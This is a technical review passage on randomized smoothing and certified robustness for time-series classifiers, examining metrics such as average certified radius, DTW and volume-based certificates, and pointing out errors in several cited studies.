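The largest chlorine class contains 2,307 of the 4,307 series in the combined training and test sets, or 53.6%, so a classifier that always predicted this class would be right a little over half the time. At σ = 1.6, the study's twelve chlorine classifiers (three network types, each in four versions) are hardly better, with accuracies between 53.7% and 55.1%. They may be predicting the same class for nearly every series, but confirming this would require a breakdown of the results by class.

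A program that always gives the same answer, like the one in the previous section that always answers "six", gets the largest possible radius, about 3.94 at σ = 1.6. The highest average radius among the twelve classifiers is 3.752. Even if errors count as zero, the program would have an ACR of 2.11 on the chlorine data, compared with about 1.77 for the plain convolutional network.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how strong noise can make a smoothed classifier stop predicting a class. Each class occupies a region of the input space. If that region is narrow compared with the noise level σ, most noisy copies of an input from the region fall outside it, and the smoothed classifier predicts a neighboring class. Classes with narrow regions therefore disappear first as σ increases.

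*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant classifier can reach any average certified radius (ACR) with enough noisy copies. Its example compares two classifiers on two equally common classes, with σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, and the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant answer | ACR, 90% of copies correct |
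|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The second classifier's majority vote is right on every input, and the constant classifier is right on half. But the constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 copies, and again with 200 or more. Its ACR keeps growing with the number of copies, while the second classifier's ACR can never exceed 1.28.

ACR also rises far more when a model improves on easy inputs than when it improves on hard ones. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that the training methods with the best ACR on CIFAR-10 photographs did better than ordinary noise training on easy photographs but worse on hard ones. They confirmed the bias by neglecting hard photographs in training, which gave them the highest ACR on that dataset.

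They recommend publishing how p_A, here the share of a series' noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly, is distributed over the whole test set. If the classifier gave every series in the chlorine data the same label, this share would be 100% for about 54% of the series and zero for the rest, which would make the problem obvious.

### Masks compared with separate networks

The next table compares the plain network, five separately trained networks and the two kinds of mask. The last column is the average radius times the accuracy, which equals the standard ACR if the study averaged over correct answers only.

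| Test | Version | Accuracy | Average radius | Radius × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CricketX, convolutional, σ = 0.4 | Plain | 83.1% | 0.814 | 0.68 |
| | Five networks | 84.6% | 0.862 | 0.73 |
| | Scattered masks | 84.4% | 0.862 | 0.73 |
| | Masked stretches | 81.5% | 0.874 | 0.71 |
| CricketY, attention, σ = 1.6 | Plain | 75.4% | 1.619 | 1.22 |
| | Five networks | 74.4% | 1.777 | 1.32 |
| | Scattered masks | 64.9% | 1.699 | 1.10 |
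| | Masked stretches | 62.1% | 1.965 | 1.22 |
| SyntheticControl, convolutional, σ = 1.6 | Plain | 98.7% | 1.182 | 1.17 |
| | Five networks | 98.3% | 1.196 | 1.18 |
| | Scattered masks | 45.0% | 1.469 | 0.66 |
| | Masked stretches | 65.7% | 1.315 | 0.86 |

At moderate noise on CricketX, masks did about as well as an ensemble of five networks. In the other two tests, they raised the average radius but sharply reduced accuracy. On CricketY, masking stretches of the recording increased the average radius by 21% but lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, so the product of the two did not change. On SyntheticControl, scattered masks gave the largest average radius, but the classifier was wrong more than half the time.

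Masks reduced the recurrent network's accuracy on all three gesture datasets at every noise level. Dong and colleagues suggest that a missing value disrupts a recurrent network because it processes readings in sequence, while a convolutional network can fill the gap from neighboring readings. They recommend masks only for convolutional and attention networks. The table shows that accuracy needs to be checked separately even for those networks, though differences of two or three points could be due to chance with 390 test gestures.

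Masks save training time. On CricketX, training took 110 to 111 time units with masks and 530 for the five networks. Masks save no time after training, because both methods need 5,000 network runs for a decision based on 1,000 noisy copies. A plain network could use the same 5,000 runs on 5,000 noisy copies, which would raise the largest possible radius from 2.46σ to 2.99σ. For gestures at σ = 0.1, where votes are already nearly unanimous, this would probably increase the radii more than masks did, since the best masked convolutional network gained only 4%.

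### Attacks on the smoothed classifiers

Dong and colleagues also attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, using σ = 0.4 for the smoothed versions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Dataset and size of change | Undefended | Plain smoothed | Five networks | Scattered masks | Masked stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
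| Chlorine, 1.00 | 100% | 96% | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| CricketX, 0.25 | 22% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| CricketX, 1.00 | 67% | 32% | 25% | 33% | 39% |

On CricketX, smoothing halved the success rate at a change of 1.00, which is larger than any radius that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at this noise level. Masks gave no further benefit for a change of that size, and five separate networks did best.

The chlorine results strongly favor masks on attack success, but this measure has the same weakness as ACR. Attacks on a classifier that ignores its input would never succeed, because its answer never changes. With scattered masks, the convolutional classifier was 58.5% accurate on unaltered series. If the 24% refers to series that it originally classified correctly, its accuracy under the weakest attack was about 44%, while the constant answer would still be right on about 54% of the series.

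### Gas spectra

Smoothing seemed to raise accuracy in *VOC-Certifire* (Sy, Al Ibrahim and Farooq, 2024), a study that identified twelve volatile organic compounds, such as ethanol, by how strongly each gas absorbs radiation at different frequencies. Each spectrum has 229 values at frequencies between 220 and 330 GHz. The test data were 591 simulated spectra and 36 measured with a terahertz spectrometer, six for each of six gases.

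Pressure is the main difficulty, because higher pressure broadens the peaks in a spectrum. The baseline network, VOC-net, was trained on 1,377 simulated spectra covering the full range of pressures. VOC-lite was trained on twelve spectra, one per gas, all at the same pressure. VOC-plus was trained on 1,000 altered versions of each of those twelve, with broader peaks, shifted baselines and added noise. VOC-certifire runs VOC-plus on altered copies of the test spectrum and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

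| Model | Accuracy, simulated spectra | Accuracy, measured spectra | Measured errors given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC-net | 97.4% | 88.8% | 3 of 36 |
| VOC-lite | 47.5% | 50.2% | 30 of 36 |
| VOC-plus | 81.7% | 65% | 18 of 36 |
| VOC-certifire | 99% | 94% | 1 of 36 |

The error counts do not match the accuracies for any of the four models. Thirty errors, for example, would mean an accuracy of 17%, not 50.2%. VOC-certifire ranks first on measured spectra by both measures, but it leads VOC-net by only about two spectra. The rise from 81.7% to 99% on simulated spectra is much larger. VOC-plus was trained on altered spectra, so the voting copies probably resemble its training data more than the original test spectra do.

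The certificate applies to this vote only if every copy contains Gaussian noise at the full level σ. If so, broadening the peaks and shifting the baseline do not invalidate it, provided the broadening spreads values out without amplifying them. But Sy and colleagues describe the vote as using all three alterations and the guarantee as using Gaussian noise alone, so the 99% and the certified radii may belong to different classifiers.

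The main comparison of noise levels used 1,000 copies and plotted certified accuracy as curves. As usual, the radii grew and accuracy fell as the noise increased. Curves for other types of noise show how well the classifier handles unfamiliar noise, but they provide no guarantees. The version of the study in Sy (2025), *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection in Complex Environments*, has σ² in the formula in place of σ/2. This is probably a misprint, but using it would overstate every radius at noise levels above 0.5.

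The broadened training spectra and the vote let the classifier recognize a gas at a new pressure, but the study does not show that pressure changes stay within the certified radius. *Robust one-shot spectroscopic multi-component gas mixture detection via randomized smoothing* extends the approach to gas mixtures and adds synthetic spectra to the training data to imitate unknown substances.

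## Wearable-sensor guarantees stated in statistical features or time warping

Every radius so far has been an ℓ2 distance, which compares two recordings reading by reading, but movements rarely line up that closely. Belkhouja (2024), in *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning*, describes real sensor series as prone to scaling, warping and shifts in time. Two studies therefore state their guarantees differently, one using statistics such as the mean of each channel and the other using a distance that allows for stretching and shifting. In both studies, the proof supports much less than the stated guarantee.

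### What ℓ2 distance gets wrong

Moving the bump in the readings 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 one reading earlier gives 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0. This keeps the bump's shape but changes the signal by an ℓ2 distance of 2, which is 82% of its norm of 2.45. Replacing the peak value of 2 with 0 changes the signal by the same distance, but splits the bump in two.

Walking at two steps a second gives an accelerometer signal roughly like a 2 Hz wave. At UCI HAR's 50 readings a second, shifting such a wave by one reading (0.02 seconds) changes it by about 25% of its norm, and shifting it by an eighth of a second changes it by 141%. For comparison, the loudest noise on the CricketX gestures in the previous section gave an average radius of about 12% of the signal's norm.

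Such a shift may be harmless in practice, although an ℓ2 certificate can't prove it. Windows in a training set start at arbitrary points in a stride, so a network has probably learned to ignore the starting point.

ℓ2 distance can also be too generous. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found chlorine series from different classes that were at most 0.3 apart. A classifier that labels two such series correctly can't have certified radii for them that add up to more than 0.3, because the two certified regions would overlap. A large radius on one of them therefore means a small radius or a wrong answer on the other. CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about WISDM, a phone-accelerometer dataset with six activities: a change that is small in ℓ2 terms can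 turn a window into one that belongs to another activity.

### Attacks limited by statistics

Under Belkhouja and Doppa's alternative, TSA-STAT, an attacked series counts as similar to the original if certain statistics of each channel each change by no more than a set limit. These statistics are the mean, standard deviation and root mean square, plus either skewness (lopsidedness) or kurtosis (the weight of extreme values).

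The attack replaces each reading x with a polynomial such as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with separate coefficients for each position in the series. It adjusts the coefficients step by step to make the network predict a wrong target class while keeping the statistics close to their original values. On WISDM and on HAPT, a dataset of twelve activities and changes of posture, the attack produced the target class at least 70% of the time in most tests.

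Belkhouja and Doppa also prove that polynomial transformations can produce altered series that additive perturbations cannot. This holds only when the same transformation has to work on many series. For a single series, adding the difference between the altered and original versions to the original produces the same altered series.

Training on these attacks raised accuracy on unaltered data in some cases, from 90% to 97% for one network on SyntheticControl and from 83% to 96% for another on the chlorine data. Training on standard attacks lowered accuracy. The researchers take the drop as evidence that standard attacks produce series that belong to another class. This evidence is weak, because training on attacks often lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs too, even though the small changes leave the subject recognizable.

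### The smoothing procedure and its bound

The certificate uses two Gaussian noise distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ. One has mean zero, and the other has mean μ_P, which holds one constant offset for each channel.

1. Add noise from each cloud to the series and run the network, up to 5,000 times per cloud.
2. Count the votes for each class under both clouds, and decline to certify if the winners differ.
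3. If the vote under the offset cloud is unanimous, return the largest offset in μ_P as the bound δ.
4. Otherwise, compute δ from the shares p₁ and p₂ of the two leading classes under the offset cloud.

The last step relies on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, with an adjustable parameter α. Changing the winning class requires the two sets of votes to differ by at least

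K = −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2(½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α))).

Running the same network on both clouds can't make them more different than they already are. If the divergence between the clouds is below K, the winner therefore stays the same. Belkhouja and Doppa turn this into

δ² = max over α of 2K/(αS),

where S is the sum of all the entries of Σ. They state that the network's answer stays the same for every altered series whose channel means differ from the original's by at most δ.

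Belkhouja and Doppa's formula contains an error. The divergence between the two noise distributions is (α/2)μ_PᵀΣ⁻¹μ_P, but they use Σ in place of Σ⁻¹. Their bound therefore grows as the noise shrinks and becomes infinite when there is no noise. For independent noise with variance s on each value, the printed bound is 1/s times the correct one, so it is right only when s = 1.

The study used variances of about 0.1, or a noise level (standard deviation) of about 0.32. At that setting, a printed bound of 1 should be 0.1. If the noise was also independent at each of the 200 time steps while Σ described only the channels, the correct bound would shrink by another factor of √200, to about 0.007. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' method, the procedure also uses the raw vote shares without allowing for sampling error.

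### The activity-recognition results

The study reports 83% certified accuracy on WISDM at δ = 0 and about 28% at δ = 1, using offsets of 0.01, a variance of 0.1 and 1,000 draws. On HAPT, training on TSA-STAT attacks raised certified accuracy by about 20 points at δ = 0 and 10 points at δ = 1. The other results appear only as curves.

The 83% is the accuracy of the vote under noise. The figure for δ = 1 is hard to accept even by the study's own printed algorithm, which gives a series with a unanimous vote a bound equal to the offset, 0.01 here. Every bound of 1 or more must then come from a series whose noisy copies did not all get the same answer, so the most stable series receive the smallest guarantees.

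Belkhouja and Doppa also observe that certified accuracy falls faster with more noise, and conclude that the inputs are unstable under strong noise. Omitting the inverse would produce the same pattern, because the bound then shrinks as the variance grows.

### Which series fall outside the certificate

Even with the formula corrected, the proof would compare only two noise distributions that differ by a constant on each channel. It would cover a sensor that reads slightly too high throughout the window, but not every series with a similar mean, because a series can change in other ways without changing its mean.

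Over whole strides at a steady speed, a walker's acceleration, excluding gravity, averages nearly zero, so the mean on each axis is close to what the phone would read if the person stood still in the same posture. If the certificate held as stated, the classifier would have to give a certified walking window and a standing window with the same means the same label, so a classifier that tells them apart contradicts the certificate.

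Two series can still be far apart when more of their statistics match. The readings 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 describe a fast oscillation, while the same values in the order 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 describe one slow swing. Both series have the same mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and root mean square, yet the ℓ2 distance between them equals the norm of either one. Belkhouja and Doppa started with nine statistics, of which only autocorrelation, the similarity of a series to a delayed copy of itself, depends on the order of the readings. They dropped it after testing how well the attack could satisfy each limit. The remaining statistics ignore order, so the example also undermines the claim that they keep a series in its true class.

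The study uses a lemma to extend its bound on the mean to the other statistics, but the derivation lets the mean vary while the readings stay fixed. In fact, adding a constant to every reading changes the mean but not the standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis, so a guarantee about such offsets does not cover changes in those three statistics.

The ordinary theorem already covers constant offsets. Adding c to all 600 values of a WISDM window changes the window by 24.5c in ℓ2 norm. The largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies allow is 3.2σ, which covers offsets up to 0.13σ, or about 0.04 when σ = 0.32.

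A valid guarantee over statistics would need a different classifier, such as one that receives only the statistics, as in Sah and Ghasemzadeh's experiment with 45 summary values per window. Smoothing could then add noise to those values, and the usual radius would apply to changes in the statistics. Any reordering of the window that preserved the statistics would get the same prediction, so the classifier could distinguish activities by the order of movements only through statistics that capture order.

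### Distance with time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) handles shifts by matching each reading to one or more readings in the other series before comparing values. The matching starts with the two first readings, ends with the two last, and never goes backward in either series. The distance is the smallest total that any permitted matching π gives:

DTW(x, x′) = min over π of √(Σ (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)²), summed over the matched pairs (i, j).

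In the seven-reading example, DTW can match each part of the bump to its shifted counterpart, so the distance is 0. Replacing the peak with 0 still gives a distance of 1.41. In practice, DTW is usually limited to matching readings at most w steps apart.

Researchers first used such distances for attacks and training. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) describes an attack that picks a random matching and searches for a misclassified series that stays close to the original under that matching. In *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) train networks to withstand changes measured by a related alignment score. They report more robust networks, based on experiments rather than certificates.

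*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first certificate in DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detection, where the only labels are "normal" and "anomalous", not to activity recognition. None of the paper's eight datasets, which include spacecraft telemetry, server loads and credit-card transactions, contains human movement.

### From an ℓ2 radius to a DTW radius

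An anomaly detector gives each window a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to copies of the window, denoise them, and take the median score. They chose a percentile because a few extreme scores can distort an average. With the median, the decision matches a majority vote between "alarm" and "no alarm", and the ℓ2 radius r is the standard σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

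To convert r into a DTW radius, they use the Keogh lower bound, which is quick to compute and never exceeds the DTW distance. The highest and lowest values of the original series within w steps of each reading form an upper and a lower envelope around the series. The bound is the ℓ2 norm of the amounts by which the altered series falls outside this envelope.

A series can move a long way without leaving its envelope. Let Δᵢ be the furthest that reading i can move and still stay inside, and let R = √(ΣΔᵢ²) be the total slack. If r is no larger than R, some altered series outside the ℓ2 guarantee has a lower bound of zero, and the method certifies nothing. If r is larger, Liu and colleagues give the DTW radius as

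e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest Δᵢ.

The proof does not support a value this large. The derivation assumes that an attacker who has used all the slack does best to put the rest of the change into a single reading. Spreading it over all the readings in proportion to their slack leaves less outside the envelope, and the smallest possible amount is r − R. With 50 readings that each have a slack of 0.05 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.31 and the corrected one 0.15. The share of windows with a nonzero certificate does not change, since both formulas require r to exceed R.

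The original objection applies even to the corrected certificate. The proof shows that every series within DTW distance e also lies within ℓ2 distance r, so the DTW guarantee covers only series that the ℓ2 guarantee already covered. Time shifts that fall outside the ℓ2 radius are still not covered.

### Results on anomaly detection

Liu and colleagues tested three existing detectors with 1,000 noisy copies, windows of 50 readings and w = 4. They measured detection by the F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. The table gives results for the detector COUTA on server data and on UCR-1, a single-channel benchmark. Without smoothing, its F1-score was 0.675 on the server data and 0.672 on UCR-1. The average radii come from the printed formula, so they are too high.

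| Noise level σ | Servers: F1 | Average DTW radius | Share certified | UCR-1: F1 | Average DTW radius | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.025 | 52% | 0.871 | 0.023 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 78% | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 0.673 | 0.121 | 83% | 0.919 | 0.309 | 75% |
| 2.0 | 0.315 | 0.456 | 95% | 0.821 | 0.541 | 83% |

"Share certified" counts every window with a nonzero radius, even if the answer is wrong, so it has the constant-answer problem from the previous section. On the credit-card data at σ = 0.5, COUTA's F1-score fell from 0.192 to 0.003, while 99.86% of windows received a certificate. Only 0.17% of that test data is anomalous, so a detector that never raised an alarm would almost always be right.

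Some of the reported radii are also impossible. With 1,000 copies and σ = 0.5, no ℓ2 radius can exceed 1.23, and the DTW radius can't exceed the ℓ2 radius. But the largest radii reported for the DeepSVDDTS detector on three datasets are 2.24, 2.32 and 2.35.

Allowing more warping weakens the certificate. On the server data at σ = 0.5, raising w from 2 to 10 lowered the share certified from 83% to 71%. With windows of 200 readings and w = 10, the share was 33%. Liu and colleagues attribute weak results on some datasets to the data's many channels and large variations, both of which increase the slack.

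They also ran the DTW attack against COUTA with a budget of 1.0, well above its average certified radii. The table gives F1-scores.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | ℓ2-certified, attacked | DTW-certified, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

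The DTW-certified detector did best on all four. Its advantage has to come from how it processes its input, for example the denoising step, because computing the DTW certificate's radius does not change a detector's answer. The smaller differences may also reflect variation between runs, since COUTA's undefended score on the server data is 0.575 here and 0.675 in the main comparison.

### What an activity classifier would need

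Liu and colleagues name classification as future work. The extension requires little new mathematics because the conversion from ℓ2 to DTW doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs. A classifier could therefore take the radius from its ordinary majority vote and subtract the slack R.

The main obstacle is the slack, which the ℓ2 radius must exceed before the DTW radius rises above zero. For the 2 Hz walking wave at 50 readings a second, the slack is about 27% of the signal's norm with w = 1, 57% with w = 2 and 119% with w = 4. For one axis of a UCI HAR window, scaled to a variance of 1, the slack at w = 4 is about 13.5. Certifying a larger ℓ2 radius than that with 10,000 noisy copies would require a noise level above 4.2, over four times the size of a typical reading, even if the classifier gave every copy the same answer.

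Windows of sitting or lying still are nearly flat, so their slack is small and a certificate is easier to obtain. The method would therefore work best for activities where time shifts hardly matter. A tighter lower bound could help in some cases, but not when a permitted warp already moves the series beyond r, because the warped series has a true DTW distance of zero from the original. Certifying walking would require either much larger ℓ2 radii or a proof that treats shifts directly, closer to the guarantees for named distortions in the next section.

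### Wasserstein distance

A third way to compare series treats a signal as a pile of material spread over time and measures the cost of moving it. This is the Wasserstein distance. For two series u and v with no negative values, each adding up to 1, it is

W(u, v) = Σᵢ |(u₁ + … + uᵢ) − (v₁ + … + vᵢ)|.

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, built an attack and tested it on single-channel heartbeat recordings. The attack is a form of projected gradient descent that limits both the change to any single reading and the Wasserstein distance. Its success rate was 62%, 74% and 100% on three datasets.

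They then tried Wasserstein smoothing, an existing method for images. It describes each change as a plan for moving material between neighboring positions and adds Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, to that plan. If the average score of the correct class is p, the certified distance is

ζ = (σ/2√2) · ln(p/(1 − p)),

where σ sets the size of the Laplace noise.

Smoothing with σ = 0.1 restored the right answer for some recordings that the attack had altered only slightly, but it helped little beyond a distance of 0.06. When the attack could change single readings by up to 0.2 instead of 0.1, smoothing barely helped at any distance. Two recordings altered by about 0.06 looked almost the same as the originals.

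The certified results, at σ = 0.01, are doubtful. Wang and colleagues used 100 noisy copies, and even a unanimous vote shows only that p is above 0.933 at the usual failure probability of 0.001. That gives a certified radius of about 0.009, yet they plot certified accuracy at radii beyond 0.1. They also report 100% certified accuracy at very small radii, although none of the networks they list for the three main datasets is 100% accurate.

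Accelerometer data would fit this method poorly. The readings are often negative, so they would need shifting and rescaling to add up to 1, and the rescaling would hide differences in how vigorous a movement is. Smoothing also stopped helping at a small distance on heartbeats. When the seven-reading bump from the start of this section is scaled to add up to 1, shifting it by one reading moves it a Wasserstein distance of 1, about 17 times that distance.

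## Guarantees against changes of volume and sensor distortions

A small ℓ2 radius rarely covers an ordinary distortion, because turning up the volume or starting a recording slightly later changes nearly every value. Raising a clip's volume by 3 decibels changes its waveform by 41% of its norm, far more than ordinary smoothing usually certifies. Another form of smoothing randomly varies the amount of one distortion, such as a volume change, instead of adding noise to every value in the signal. Its certificate covers only that distortion, but over a much wider range.

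### Adding noise to the volume setting

Turning a clip x up by β decibels multiplies its waveform by a constant:

ψ_β(x) = 10^(β/20) · x.

A negative β turns the clip down. Two changes in a row add up:

ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = 10^(β/20) · 10^(γ/20) · x = ψ_(β+γ)(x).

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) uses this property to extend the usual theorem. The smoothed classifier draws many volume changes β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, now in decibels. It classifies the clip at each resulting volume and takes the majority answer. If someone has already changed the volume by γ, the random changes produce ψ_(β+γ)(x). The network therefore classifies the same family of clips, but with volume changes centered on γ instead of 0.

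The rest follows the proof by Cohen and colleagues, with one number in place of a long list. If class A wins a share p_A of the votes, it keeps its majority as long as

|γ| < σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 3 dB, a class that wins 84.1% of the votes keeps its majority for any volume increase or decrease of less than 3 dB. In open air, sound drops by about 3 dB when a speaker moves from 1 meter to 1.4 meters away.

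Because only one number is random, the clip's length no longer matters, and the 42 dB penalty for a one-second recording disappears. A range in decibels also means the same thing at every recording level, whereas an ℓ2 radius depends on the gain, which is why Park and colleagues want studies to report it.

### The keyword experiment

Fischer and colleagues tested volume changes on the earlier, 30-word version of Speech Commands. Their software converts each clip to a table of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compressed form of log-mel features, and passes it to ResNet-50, a standard image network. They used volume noise of 3 dB. The base classifier got 93 of the 100 test clips right.

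| Volume change, up or down | Largest multiplier | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dB | 1.12 | 92% |
| 2 dB | 1.26 | 89% |
| 3 dB | 1.41 | 83% |
| 4 dB | 1.58 | 69% |

The paper restates these ranges as ±1.12 to ±1.58 dB, but those figures are the multipliers. The ranges are 1 to 4 dB by the paper's formula.

Smoothing reduced the number of correct answers by at most one in this test, far less than the loud waveform noise did in the digit experiments. But with only 100 clips, a result of 83% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 90%. Fischer and colleagues also did not test the ordinary network at other volumes, so the experiment does not show how much robustness the vote added.

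### Rounding and clipping

The proof assumes that volume changes add up exactly, but 16-bit files store rounded values. Saving an altered clip rounds it once, and the smoothing step changes the volume and rounds it again. The result differs slightly from a clip given the combined change in one step, so the network might label the two differently.

Fischer and colleagues close this gap with a second layer of smoothing:

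1. Apply 150 random volume changes to the clip.
2. At each volume, run the network on 400 copies with ordinary Gaussian noise on the waveform, and take the majority answer.
3. Accept that answer as a vote if its ℓ2 radius covers the rounding error, which they bound at 0.005.
4. Compute the volume range from the 150 votes, after subtracting 0.05 from the lower bound on the winner's share.

The subtraction accounts for random volumes at which the rounding error exceeds its bound. With 150 unanimous votes, it lowers the largest certifiable range from 5.4 dB to 4.1 dB. One dissenting vote would lower it to 3.8 dB, so the 69 clips certified at 4 dB must all have had unanimous votes. The proof does not cover the 4 dB result, because the researchers bounded the rounding error only for volume changes up to 3 dB.

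The two layers need 60,000 network runs per clip, which took an average of 26.8 seconds on a computer with two graphics cards. To certify a radius of 0.005 with 400 copies, the inner noise level can be as low as 0.0026, about 26 dB below typical speech.

The rounding bound is statistical and held for only about 75% of clips. If the other 25% were all certified, the share of clips with a valid guarantee at 3 dB would fall from 83% to 58%.

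A second method bounds the error for each received clip by considering every original that could have produced it. For volume changes up to 1.05 dB, this bound was at most 0.005 on 68 of 100 altered clips and at most 0.0055 on 92. Allowing a slightly larger rounding error in the main experiment would therefore probably have covered most of the quarter of clips it missed.

The other eight clips had much larger errors because amplification caused clipping, and turning the volume down afterward cannot restore the lost peaks. Raising the volume by 3 dB and saving the result causes clipping in any clip with a peak above 0.71.

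### Unequal ranges for louder and quieter sound

Gaussian noise on the decibel scale gives equal protection in both directions. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, instead draw the multiplier from a Rayleigh distribution, which takes only positive values and is lopsided. With the median set to 1, the probability of a multiplier below z is 1 − 2^(−z²). The same worst-case argument then gives the certified range of multipliers:

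√(−log₂ p_A) < multiplier < √(−log₂(1 − p_A)).

The table gives this range in decibels and compares it with Gaussian noise that has the same standard deviation on that scale, 5.6 dB.

| Winner's share of the votes | Rayleigh range | Gaussian range |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2.9 to +2.4 dB | ±2.9 dB |
| 90% | −8.2 to +5.2 dB | ±7.1 dB |
| 99% | −18.4 to +8.2 dB | ±13.0 dB |

The Rayleigh version would suit a keyword spotter that often picks up speech from across a room. Muravev and Petiushko name audio volume as a use for their method, but they tested it on photographs, using a brightness adjustment called gamma correction. The smoothed classifier was hardly more robust in practice than a network trained on the same adjustments and run once. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they accounted for rounding to 8 bits per color.

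Scaling every clip to the same level already protects keyword spotters against volume changes, apart from rounding and clipping, and requires only one run of the network. Smoothing over volume is more useful where the size of the signal carries information. Running produces larger accelerometer readings than walking, so an activity classifier should not discard their size, but it should tolerate a sensor that reads 10% (0.8 dB) too high.

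### Sets of labels for an automotive classifier

*Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification* (Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2024) generalizes smoothing to arbitrary transformations of the input and combines it with conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels rather than a single label. The team, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, demonstrated the method on a time-series classifier for an automotive application.

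Conformal prediction builds the sets so that they contain the correct label at a chosen rate. Suppose the target is 90% and we have 999 labeled recordings that the network was not trained on. We score each recording as 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to its correct label, then take the 900th smallest score as a threshold. For a new recording, we score every label the same way, and the set contains those with scores at or below the threshold. If the new recording comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the set contains that label at least 90% of the time.

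This argument assumes that the new recording and the calibration recordings are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that noise or an attack on the test data easily breaks this condition. According to *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024), randomized smoothed conformal prediction was the first method to certify conformal sets against adversarial noise.

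Smoothing limits how far a distortion can move a score. If S is a label's average score over the noise, a change of size r can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) + r/σ). If we calibrate on averaged scores and then raise the threshold by the same formula, every correct label that would have been in the set without the distortion stays in it. With volume noise of σ = 3 dB and changes up to 1.5 dB, a threshold of 0.80 rises to 0.91. A label then needs an average probability of 9% instead of 20% to enter the set, so the sets grow.

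Franco and colleagues tested their classifier under several types and strengths of disturbance typical of time series. They report that it was consistently more robust than standard conformal prediction and kept its accuracy high. This result is empirical and applies to the disturbances they tested. Such a comparison also has to account for the size of the prediction sets, since a set of all possible labels always includes the correct one.

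The limit on an averaged score is proven, although estimating the average from a finite number of copies adds a small chance of error. The 90% rate is also proven, but only as an average over all recordings, so the sets could miss the right label for every recording from one unusual vehicle and still meet the target. Franco and colleagues also bound performance in new domains by calibrating on differences in configuration within their training data. This bound is reliable only if future differences resemble those in the data, which no proof can establish in advance.

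A fault may also affect only one part of a sensor's output. *Class-Conditional Robust Conformal Prediction for Structured Perturbations* (Marchante Arjona, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2025) addresses this for images with several spectral channels by concentrating the smoothing noise in particular channels and adapting it to each class. A motion sensor with one faulty axis poses a similar problem, but the paper does not study time series.

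### Rotated sensors, shifted starts and echoes

A vote can use any random distortion, but some are much easier to certify. *GSmooth* (2022) calls a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a new setting. Volume changes are the simplest case, because the new setting is the sum of the first two.

Two constant offsets applied in turn also equal a single offset, their sum. For a three-axis accelerometer, we can therefore draw one random offset per axis instead of adding noise to every reading. With 10,000 randomly shifted copies, a unanimous vote would certify an offset of up to 1.85σ on each of the three axes at once, compared with 0.13σ for ordinary noise on a 600-value WISDM window. A miscalibrated sensor may have the wrong gain as well as an offset. Two such combined errors are still equivalent to one gain and one offset, but their parameters do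 not simply add up because the order of the gain and offset matters. *General Lipschitz* (2023) provides a framework for certifying combinations of resolvable transformations.

Turning a phone by 10 degrees can change its accelerometer signal by up to 17% of its norm, mostly by moving gravity from one axis to another. The angles of rotations about one fixed axis add up, so smoothing with random angles that have a standard deviation of 10 degrees could certify turns of up to 24.6 degrees with 1,000 rotated copies of the signal. The combined effect of rotations about different axes depends on their order, so certifying them needs a more general proof.

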